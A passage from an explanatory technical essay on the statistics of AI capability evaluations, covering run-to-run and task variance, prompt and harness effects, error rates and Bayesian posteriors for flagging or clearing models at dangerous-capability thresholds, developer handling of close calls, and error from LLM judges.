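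### The same tasks or new ones

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance into prediction noise, which comes from rerunning the model on the same questions, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang argues that considering prediction noise alone is enough only when the test is meant to measure performance on those specific questions, as in a driving theory test with published questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to Executive Gov's summary, benchmark accuracy applies to a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy to a broader population of similar ones.

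A capability threshold nearly always concerns the broader population of tasks, not just the 40 an evaluator happened to write. Fresh tasks are therefore the better default for a retest, although 31.8% is too high if the evaluator can control the mix of difficulties. If every new set had exactly 20 tasks that are easy for this model and 20 that are hard, the variance would be 1.9 again. An evaluator can only match difficulty roughly, since nobody knows in advance which tasks will be easy for a new model.

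Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance on 99 recent programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. If B is the variance of the success probabilities between problems and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a score based on N problems and R runs of each is

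same problems: W / (N · R)

new problems: (B + W / R) / N

More runs reduce W's contribution but not B's. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. For most models, Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The gain from reruns would probably be larger at a higher temperature.

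They also checked the shortcut of treating all 495 results for a model as independent coin tosses. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for a retest on new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for a retest on the same problems.

Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. In these comparisons, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. That doesn't happen when one model's score is compared with a fixed threshold, so Wang's results may not apply to pass/fail decisions.

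### Agents on repeated tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest of these rerun studies. It used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automatic tests of each fix. Three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings made 12 configurations, and ten runs of each gave 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

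Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then a slightly different phrase. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Small differences in rounding and in how a server groups requests can cause such a split.

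Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. These figures apply only to reruns on the same 500 bugs. Across such reruns, the model Devstral-2 with a simple scaffold fixed an average of 63.5% of the bugs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For fresh samples of 500 similar bugs, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, twice as large.

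In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 longer tasks from professional work. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them all five times.

| What counts as a success | Share of the 87 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Passing at least once in five runs | 27.6% |
| Passing a single run, on average | 19.3% |
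| Passing all five runs | 13.8% |

A developer with a threshold of 25% would flag this model under the top definition and clear it under the other two. Each definition gives a different true score, so the developer has to choose one before calculating any error. If someone misusing a model could keep trying until it worked, the top definition is the relevant one, and a replication is a new set of five runs.

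The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. By the formulas above, the model's average score would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points on reruns of the same tasks and 4.6 points on new tasks.

Sediqin and colleagues also found signs that a rerun in a separate campaign is a different kind of replication from a rerun in the same batch. In the 87-task campaign, the result moved between fail, partial credit and pass on 25% of tasks. When they repeated 50 of those tasks in another campaign with the same configuration, the result moved on 23 (46%), compared with about 13 expected. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so something in the model service or the test environment may have changed between campaigns. An evaluator who wants φ to cover such changes has to spread the runs over time.

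### Why the verdict can stay the same

Many tasks can change result between runs while the overall pass rate barely moves. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models operate parts of web pages, such as sliders and date pickers. They ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks, giving it only screenshots. It passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, yet 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

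The exact tie was luck. If each of the 48 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical net change would be √48, or about 7 tasks, which is 2.5 percentage points. A large net change would have been very unlikely. The typical net change grows only with the square root of the number of changes. A test with 100 times as many tasks would have 100 times as many changed results, but a typical net change of only about 70 tasks, or 0.25 percentage points.

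With the same 48 unstable tasks, the chance that the verdict changes depends on how far the score is from the threshold. If the threshold were 40%, GPT-5 mini would need a net loss of 35 tasks to drop below it, five times the typical change, so the verdict would almost certainly stay the same. If the threshold were 52%, a net loss of two tasks would be enough, and the verdict would be almost as likely to change as not.

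Half the share of tasks whose results change between two runs estimates W in the formulas above, because two runs of a task differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Here W is 0.173/2 = 0.087, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points for reruns and 3.0 points for fresh tasks. Two runs of a suite are therefore enough for a rough estimate of both standard deviations.

An overall score can also be stable because it mixes in steadier measures. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran one coding agent five times on 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed some runs and failed others on 16 of these combinations, but its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. The index averages the pass rate with five ratings by another language model. The published pass counts imply a standard deviation of about six points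 for the pass rate alone, so a verdict based on it would be much less stable than the index suggests.

When a test has only one task, variation between runs cannot average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of an agent and a model improve the same program for predicting flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

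Changes in task results also don't cancel out when the results move together. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the task results varied independently, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points at the runs' average score, and less if some tasks were harder than others. So something probably shifted many results at once. The scoring may be part of the cause, since a language model wrote new marking criteria for every run.

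### Prompts and agent set-ups

Changing the set-up can change a model's score far more than rerunning the test does. On the full set of 2,910 ComponentBench tasks, GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% with screenshots and a text description of the page's controls, but 48.9% with screenshots alone. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. At almost any threshold between those two scores, it would pass every run with the first scaffold and fail every run with the second.

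To find out how much each source of variation contributes, an evaluator can cross them, which means running every task with every prompt several times. The statistical method is generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1970s for human tests and raters. It splits the variance of the results into components, and then predicts the error of any other design. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to AI tests. Without the terms for temperature, different models and judges, the formula for N tasks, V prompts and R runs is roughly

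Var(average score) = σ²_task / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_task×prompt / (N · V) + σ²_run / (N · V · R)

The task×prompt component covers wordings that help on some tasks and hurt on others. A long test can still be imprecise, because if the evaluator uses only one prompt (V = 1 in the formula), adding tasks or reruns does not reduce the prompt component.

Messing tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 200 questions, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and the prompt components accounted for only 2.7%. Spending two-thirds of the budget on reruns gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that added questions first and then prompts.

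The small prompt share depends on which prompts Messing allowed. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran too long and got cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format, much as a testing programme would discard a form with a misprint. The exclusion seems right, but it means an evaluator has to decide which prompts are acceptable replications before interpreting the components.

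Prompt effects are also much larger for some subjects than for others. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five formats, five times each. 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format. The formats were closer to five separate tests than to rewordings of one question. One asked for a choice between two outcomes, for example, and another for an exchange rate between them. This is a reason not to expect such a large share for reworded capability tasks.

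For agents, Messing treats each harness as another prompt. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals also account for new tasks and harnesses, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

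Messing estimates that the advantage a particular harness gives a particular model has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Adding this to the 40-task example raises the standard deviation of the score on fresh tasks only from 7.9 points to 8.6. With 4,000 tasks, it raises it from 0.8 to 3.6, so nearly all the error would come from the harness. The error would be larger for a fixed threshold, because the 3.5 points leave out any effect that a harness has on all models alike.

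Whether to count that variation as error depends on what the threshold is for. If it concerns how a model will behave for users with many different harnesses, the evaluator should sample several harnesses and count the variation between them as error. A threshold for a dangerous capability usually concerns what somebody could get the model to do, so averaging over weak harnesses would understate the risk. In that case, it makes more sense to hold the strongest set-up the evaluator can find constant, define the true score for that set-up, and use new runs on new tasks as the retest.

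## Calculating the chance that a model is wrongly cleared or flagged

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised to strengthen safeguards or delay release. Developers usually describe the level in words, for example as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. They use test scores as evidence of whether a model has reached it.

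A flag on such a test works like a pass on an exam, since both follow from a score at or above a mark.

| Testing term | Equivalent in a capability evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| True score | The model's average success rate over all possible repetitions of the evaluation |
| Observed score | Its successes on the tasks it actually attempted |
| Pass mark | The number of successes at which the developer flags the model |
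| True pass mark | The success rate that counts as reaching the threshold |
| False fail | A wrongly cleared model, truly at or above the threshold |
| False pass | A wrongly flagged model, truly below it |

The names of the errors can be misleading. A dangerous model that the developer clears is a false fail, because its true score reaches the cutoff but its observed score does not. AI developers should usually worry most about this error, whereas licensing boards usually worry most about false passes. Anyone who runs evaluation scores through software written for exams should check which error rate it reports.

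### Error rates before the test

Suppose an evaluation has 40 tasks, the developer flags any model with 20 or more successes, and the threshold is a true success rate of 50%. (The 40-task test in the previous section had a mark of 22.) A replication is 40 new tasks from the same pool, with one run of each and the same agent set-up, so the binomial model applies. A model truly at 55% should be flagged, and the chance that the developer clears it is the chance of 19 or fewer successes:

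Pr(X ≤ 19) = Σ C(40, x) · 0.55^x · 0.45^(40 − x), for x from 0 to 19

This comes to 0.213. For a model with a true success rate of 45%, the chance of 20 or more successes is 0.316. Repeating the calculation for other true rates gives the conditional error curve.

| True success rate | Correct result | Chance of a wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | Clear | 0.006 |
| 0.40 | Clear | 0.130 |
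| 0.45 | Clear | 0.316 |
| Just below 0.50 | Clear | 0.563 |
| 0.50 | Flag | 0.437 |
| 0.55 | Flag | 0.213 |
| 0.60 | Flag | 0.074 |
| 0.70 | Flag | 0.002 |

The evaluation classifies models well when they are far from the threshold but poorly when they are within five points of it. The chance of at least one error also grows with each release tested. If a developer tests three models, all with a true score of 55%, and uses new tasks each time, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 1 − 0.787³, or 51%.

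### After 16 successes

Now suppose the model succeeds on 16 tasks, and the developer clears it. The error curve does not give the probability that this particular model is truly at or above 50%. That takes Bayes' rule and a prior. The beta distribution from Huynh's model makes the calculation short:

1. Choose a prior, Beta(a, b). The uniform prior is the flat curve, Beta(1, 1).
2. Add the successes to a and the failures to b. With 16 successes and 24 failures, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(17, 25).
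3. Find the area of the new curve at 0.50 and above. When a and b are whole numbers, this equals the chance of a − 1 or fewer heads in a + b − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

For Beta(17, 25), that is the chance of 16 or fewer heads in 41 tosses, which is 0.106. So with a uniform prior, the cleared model has about an 11% chance of truly being at or above the threshold.

A Beta(20, 20) prior, which puts about 80% of its weight on true rates between 40% and 60%, gives a different answer. It has the same effect as adding 19 earlier successes and 19 earlier failures to a uniform prior. After the test it becomes Beta(36, 44), and the probability that the true rate is above 50% is 0.184, the same as the chance of 35 or fewer heads in 79 fair coin tosses.

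| Successes out of 40 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being at or above 50%, uniform prior | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.106 | 0.266 | 0.378 |
| Chance of being at or above 50%, Beta(20, 20) prior | 0.036 | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.326 | 0.411 |

Both priors give the model a 50% chance of being over the threshold before the test. They differ only in how much probability they put near the threshold, but that is enough to change a decision. Suppose wrongly clearing a model is eight times as bad as wrongly flagging one, the same ratio of losses as in Hambleton and Novick's school example. The developer should then flag any model with more than a one-in-nine chance (0.111) of being over the threshold. For a model with 16 successes, that chance is just under the limit with the uniform prior and well over it with Beta(20, 20).

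The prior also affects the estimated chance that this cleared model would be flagged on a second set of 40 new tasks. That chance is about 22% with the uniform prior and about 35% with Beta(20, 20). Plugging in the raw success rate of 40%, as Subkoviak's method would, gives only 13%.

### Too few models to make a population

Exam boards can estimate how common each true score is from the scores of thousands of examinees, so they don't have to argue about priors. The next table gives γ, φ and κ for the same 40-task evaluation in two imaginary populations of models, one with true scores spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and one with true scores following Beta(20, 20).

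| Index | Uniform population | Beta(20, 20) population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| φ | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| κ | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Wrongly cleared, share of all models | 0.025 | 0.103 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of all models | 0.037 | 0.147 |
| Share of cleared models truly at or above 50% | 0.052 | 0.226 |

A developer could describe this evaluation as 94% or 75% accurate, depending on the population of models they assume. The tasks and scoring don't determine which figure is right. Frontier models barely form a population, because they are few, closely related and improving.

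With few models, the spread of true rates is almost impossible to estimate. Suppose eight models average 20 successes with a variance of 19.5, which implies a KR-21 reliability of 0.50. Even if the eight were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance would be 8.5 to 81, which corresponds to KR-21 values from below zero to 0.90.

The models are not independent draws either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ in their safeguards. Entering both in a capability study would be like counting one examinee twice. Successive models from one developer probably also share much of their training data and methods.

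Improvement between models is the hardest of these problems to fix, because collecting more data doesn't help. An exam board can usually assume that this year's candidates resemble last year's. But a developer tests a new model because it is likely to be better than the old ones, so a population of past models doesn't represent it.

### What could replace the population

One option is to give the same evaluation to a reference cohort, a fixed list of models. Most of the classical methods, including Huynh's, Hanson and Brennan's, Livingston and Lewis's and the normal approximation, then work as they do for people, and so does κ. However, the results depend largely on which models are in the cohort. Adding a few old, weak models raises reliability and γ without making the decision on the new model any more likely to be correct. A cohort is therefore useful for checking whether the tasks separate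 models at all, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely the next clearance is to be wrong.

Another option is to base the prior on the model's predecessors. Developers already reason this way informally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes "relative capability assessments" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In these, a developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe enough to release. Anthropic did something similar when it judged Claude Opus 5's AI research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5.

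A numerical example shows how much this reasoning depends on the expected improvement. Suppose the previous model's true rate was about 40%, and the developer is as sure of its forecast for the new model as the Beta(20, 20) prior implies. The new model again gets 16 successes out of 40.

| Expected improvement | Prior | Chance of being at or above 50% after 16 successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Beta(16, 24) | 0.04 |
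| 10 percentage points | Beta(20, 20) | 0.18 |
| 20 percentage points | Beta(24, 16) | 0.50 |

The test result is the same in every row, and recent trends are an unreliable guide to which row applies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A prior extrapolated from the older trend would have overstated the chance that a new model was safe. Comparing a new model with its predecessor also carries over any mistake about the predecessor. If the developer wrongly cleared the old model, a new model that scores slightly lower may also be over the threshold.

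The methods that carry over to a predecessor prior start from a distribution of true scores and update it. They are Huynh's beta-binomial model, Wainer and colleagues' posterior probability of passing, and Guo's likelihood method with a weighted ability scale. The Bayesian calculation can also produce γ and φ, but as forecasts for one model whose true score is uncertain, not as observed facts about a group.

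The last option is to publish the conditional error curve alone, without specifying a population. This needs only the error model, so the binomial calculation still works, as do Lord's compound binomial and Lee's method for graded questions. Lee's conditional IRT indices also work if someone has already estimated the item parameters. The curve alone can't give κ, which needs a group, or the probability that a cleared model is dangerous.

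It is possible to say something about the evidence in one result without a prior, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Sixteen successes are five times as probable for a model at 45% as for one at 55%:

(0.55 / 0.45)^24 · (0.45 / 0.55)^16 = (0.55 / 0.45)^8 = 5.0

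If the developer publishes only the word "cleared", the ratio is (1 − 0.316) / 0.213 = 3.2. Kaur points out that relabelling a result can never add evidence, and here it loses some, which is a good reason to publish the score.

The conditional curve seems the best foundation of the three, because people who accept the tasks and the error model can agree on it, whatever else they disagree about. But it doesn't give the probability that decision-makers most want, so it makes sense to add posteriors from a small set of priors, at least one of which allows for improvement.

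### How developers handle close results

Anthropic's system card, published in September 2026, contains several kinds of close call. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed it. CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short, but still applies its expanded biology safeguards. In a test of harmful manipulation, the score was within the range associated with a threshold, and Anthropic classifies the result as inconclusive.

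These are sensible ways to act under uncertainty. Applying the safeguards anyway means a wrong clearance does less harm, and "inconclusive" resembles the region of uncertainty that some testing programmes use for examinees near the pass mark. But the card's summary of these decisions describes the uncertainty in words, so a reader can't tell whether "some uncertainty" about CB-2 means a 2% or a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold.

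Some of the underlying tests have numerical thresholds. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, so the first score passed the threshold by only 0.01. On a different virology test, updating the software moved Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Human judgements varied more. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. An error rate that covers only the choice of tasks would miss the variation between software versions and between experts.

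The model's successor, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that it does not cross CB-2, but complains that marginal calls come down to "vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. That question has to be answered before any of the calculations here, because an error curve can't be drawn without a numerical cutoff.

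Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, likewise argue that evaluators should agree on thresholds while designing a test, because disputes at the final assessment do more damage. They also recommend testing at the critical level of difficulty and within a margin of it. Thresholds still change, though, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and novel weapons. An update can be justified, but error rates calculated for the old threshold do not apply to the new one.

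The threshold for automated research was also a close call. One sign of crossing it would be AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public risk report, but in the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

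The public would have learned more from a rough probability than from "not yet". METR later estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the uncertainty is log-normal, the chance that the pace has more than doubled is 37% with the distribution centred on 1.9, and 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval (on a log scale). METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The total would then have to reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2, which lowers the chance to between 14% and 28%. These figures are crude, and growth on benchmarks is only a proxy for the pace of research. Outsiders can't do much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

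The Frontier Model Forum says that assessment results "may include" error margins or confidence intervals, and that developers may send too many models for further testing rather than too few, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated risk tolerance, a company has no standard for deciding whether an 11% chance of wrongly clearing a model is too high.

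### Safety buffers and certificates

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The Frontier Model Forum also describes leaving room for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, since users often discover such methods after release. In the 40-task evaluation, a safety margin means flagging a model at a lower score while leaving the true threshold at 50%.

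| True success rate | Wrong result, flag at 20 | Wrong result, flag at 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.193 |
| 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.683 |
| 0.45 | 0.316 | 0.867 |
| 0.50 | 0.437 | 0.040 |
| 0.55 | 0.213 | 0.009 |

With the mark at 15, the developer almost never clears a model over the threshold, but flags most models ten points below it. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can restrict useful models and damage the tests' credibility. A longer test reduces both errors. An evaluator would need about 270 tasks to flag at least 95% of models at 50% and clear at least 95% of those at 40%.

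Recent proposals for statistical certification build the buffer into the decision rule. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system is certified if the bound is low enough. For the 40-task evaluation, the rule might be to clear a model only if a 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is below 50%. A model can have at most 14 successes and meet this condition, so the rule is the same as flagging at 15. The model with 16 successes has an upper limit of about 54%, so it would not be cleared.

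This approach is attractive because someone other than the developer sets the acceptable risk, publicly and in advance. But Levy and Perl's own statistical tools would be hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. They demonstrated the tools on an automatic braking system, and the tools treat failures as random, whereas people who misuse a model search for inputs that make it fail.

Kaur asks how many harmless responses are needed to certify that a model rarely does something harmful. If the true rate of harm is 1%, the probability that the model responds harmlessly to all n independent prompts is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at 299 prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts. For very rare harms, no practical number of prompts is enough, and Kaur concludes that certification must rest on other kinds of evidence.

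The same arithmetic applies to capability tests that look for occasional success. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, suggests sorting tasks by difficulty and setting the model's level at the difficulty where its success rate drops to a preset figure, such as 10%. With only eight tasks at a given difficulty, a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 43% chance of failing all of them and could easily be rated too low. Keeping that chance under 5% requires 29 tasks at each difficulty.

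A certificate limits the conditional error but not the share of certified models that are dangerous, which also depends on the population of models tested. Flagging at 15 clears at most 4% of models at or above the 50% threshold. Among the cleared models, 0.4% would be at or above the threshold in the uniform population and 5.4% in the Beta(20, 20) population. If every model that developers submitted were over the threshold, every certificate would be wrong.

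### What an evaluation report could state

The following proposal is inferred from the testing methods and is not an existing standard. The five items it requires are filled in here for the model with 16 successes.

| Item | Entry for the 40-task evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | A true success rate of 50%; flag at 20 of 40; both fixed before testing |
| Replication | 40 new tasks from the same pool, one run each, with the strongest known set-up |
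| Conditional errors | Wrongly cleared: 21% at a true rate of 55%, 7% at 60%. Wrongly flagged: 32% at 45%, 13% at 40% |
| Posterior | 16 successes; chance of being at or above 50% is 0.11 with a uniform prior and 0.18 with Beta(20, 20) |
| Consistency | Chance that a second set of tasks would also clear the model: 78% with the uniform prior, 65% with Beta(20, 20) |

The consistency entry follows Brennan and Wan's view that, once there is a result, the useful question is whether a repeat would give the same one. A developer with the budget for a second set of tasks should run it and report the result, since an actual repeat is better evidence than a predicted one.

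The posterior is the entry most open to abuse, because a developer that wanted to clear this model could choose the uniform prior after seeing the score and report a risk just under the one-in-nine limit. Fixing the priors in advance, along with the threshold, would prevent this. At least one prior should assume that the new model has improved on its predecessor by as much as recent models improved on theirs, and an outside evaluator could choose another. If reasonable priors give different verdicts, as they do here, the developer should either test the model on more tasks or treat it as flagged.

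## Errors the indices do not count

With a uniform prior, the model that succeeded on 16 of 40 tasks had about an 11% chance of being at or above the threshold. That probability concerns the model's true score, which is an average over repetitions, so a fault that lowers the score every time lowers the true score too:

true score = real capability + repeated error

Accuracy, consistency and the error rates cover only the random error around the true score.

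Suppose a model would succeed on 55% of the tasks under ideal conditions, but a fault in the evaluation always lowers its success rate to 45%. The developer flags any model that succeeds on at least 20 of 40 tasks. Without the fault, the developer would wrongly clear this model 21% of the time. The fault raises that figure to 68%, and every index counts these clearances as correct because 45% is below the threshold. Lengthening the test to 400 tasks, with a mark of 200, raises the figure to about 97%, and the decision would look highly accurate and consistent.

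Repeated errors can even raise the reliability coefficient. Lee and Harris point out that the variance of systematic error should count towards true-score variance if the error differs between examinees. They class such errors as threats to validity, which is the extent to which a score supports the use people make of it. To measure a repeated error, an evaluator must compare the scores with evidence from outside the evaluation or vary whatever causes the error.

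### A language model as the scorer

Many AI evaluations use a second language model as a judge of whether each answer is right. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether the classical indices can show how good such a judge is. The test required answers whose correct marks were certain, so Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu replaced about two-thirds of the missing statements with similar-sounding wrong sentences.

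Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which of the ten statements each answer contained. Its output was usable for 180 of the answers. It got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a statement that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent statements and rejected 0.1% of those present. For example, it credited one answer about refrigerators with an expansion valve that the answer never mentions, which raised the answer's total from 5 to 6.

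Zhu set several pass marks and compared the judge's pass/fail decisions with the correct ones. Zhu then applied the Livingston–Lewis method twice, once to the judge's totals and once to the error-free totals.

| Statements needed to pass | Judge's real accuracy | Livingston–Lewis, judge's totals | Livingston–Lewis, error-free totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
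| 6 | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

At a pass mark of five, the judge made the right decision 93% of the time, but the Livingston–Lewis estimate was 81%. For totals with no scoring errors, the estimate was 78%, so replacing the judge with a perfect one would have lowered the index.

The method's definition of the true score explains this. Zhu used a simple form of the method, with a test length of ten and limits of 0 and 1, which is equivalent to Huynh's beta-binomial model. In this model, the ten statements are a random sample from a larger pool, and an answer's true score is the share of that pool it contains. An answer containing 45% of the pool has a 50% chance of containing at least five of any ten statements, so the model predicts many false passes even if the judge never misreads an answer. In Zhu's data, this sampling error was much larger than the judge's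 own error.

The judge's totals got the higher estimate at a pass mark of five, probably because the judge was lenient. Its leniency raised the average total from about 5.5 to 6.0, further from the mark. At a pass mark of seven, the same leniency moved the totals closer to the mark, and the judge's totals got the lower estimate.

The Livingston–Lewis figure is instead a reasonable estimate of how often the decision matches the one a much longer checklist would give. It was too low for this judge, but such an index can also be too high. Zhu simulated a judge whose average verdict differed from the correct one, with no sampling of statements. Accuracy measured against the judge's own true score was 3 to 8 percentage points higher than the judge's real accuracy.

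KR-20 also did not isolate the judge's errors. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In Zhu's simulations, which fixed the error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. If the real judge's errors had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but they clustered within answers and questions, which raised it back to 0.522.

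The study covers one judge and, after unusable outputs were excluded, only 13 questions. Counting all 30 unusable outputs as wrong decisions lowers the real accuracy at a pass mark of five from 0.928 to 0.795. But Zhu's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. With a single judge and a single set of instructions, the data contain no variation between scorers, so no index calculated from them can isolate the judge's errors.

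### Correct labels and varied scorers

Zhu's remedy is to obtain correct labels for some of the answers or to vary the scorer. Labels are the stronger option because they show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the score, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

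corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects.

Suppose the judge in the 40-task evaluation never accepts a failure but rejects one real success in five. The model with 16 measured successes then has a corrected rate of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50, which is the threshold. With a uniform prior, its chance of being at or above the threshold is 0.52 instead of 0.11. A lenient judge instead makes a model look better than it is. With the error rates of Zhu's judge, a model with a real success rate of 40% would have a true score of 46%, and its chance of being wrongly flagged would rise from 13% to 37%.

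The reported probability can therefore account for scorer error, but doing so adds uncertainty. If the sensitivity of 0.80 comes from 50 labelled successes, the standard error of the model's success rate rises from 7.7 percentage points to 10.3. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the new model's answers as on the labelled ones. A more capable model may write wrong answers that are harder to spot, so some of the labelled answers should come from the model under test.

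Without labels, an evaluator can at least use several judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. More questions would not settle such a disagreement, because a strict judge is strict on all of them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates how far this limits an evaluation that gives each answer a rating from a single judge. However many questions it has, its reliability cannot exceed

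variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' disagreements about particular systems)

For MT-Bench questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current models on that panel. Rotating the judges across questions cancels their average differences in strictness at no extra cost, but errors they all share remain in the score.

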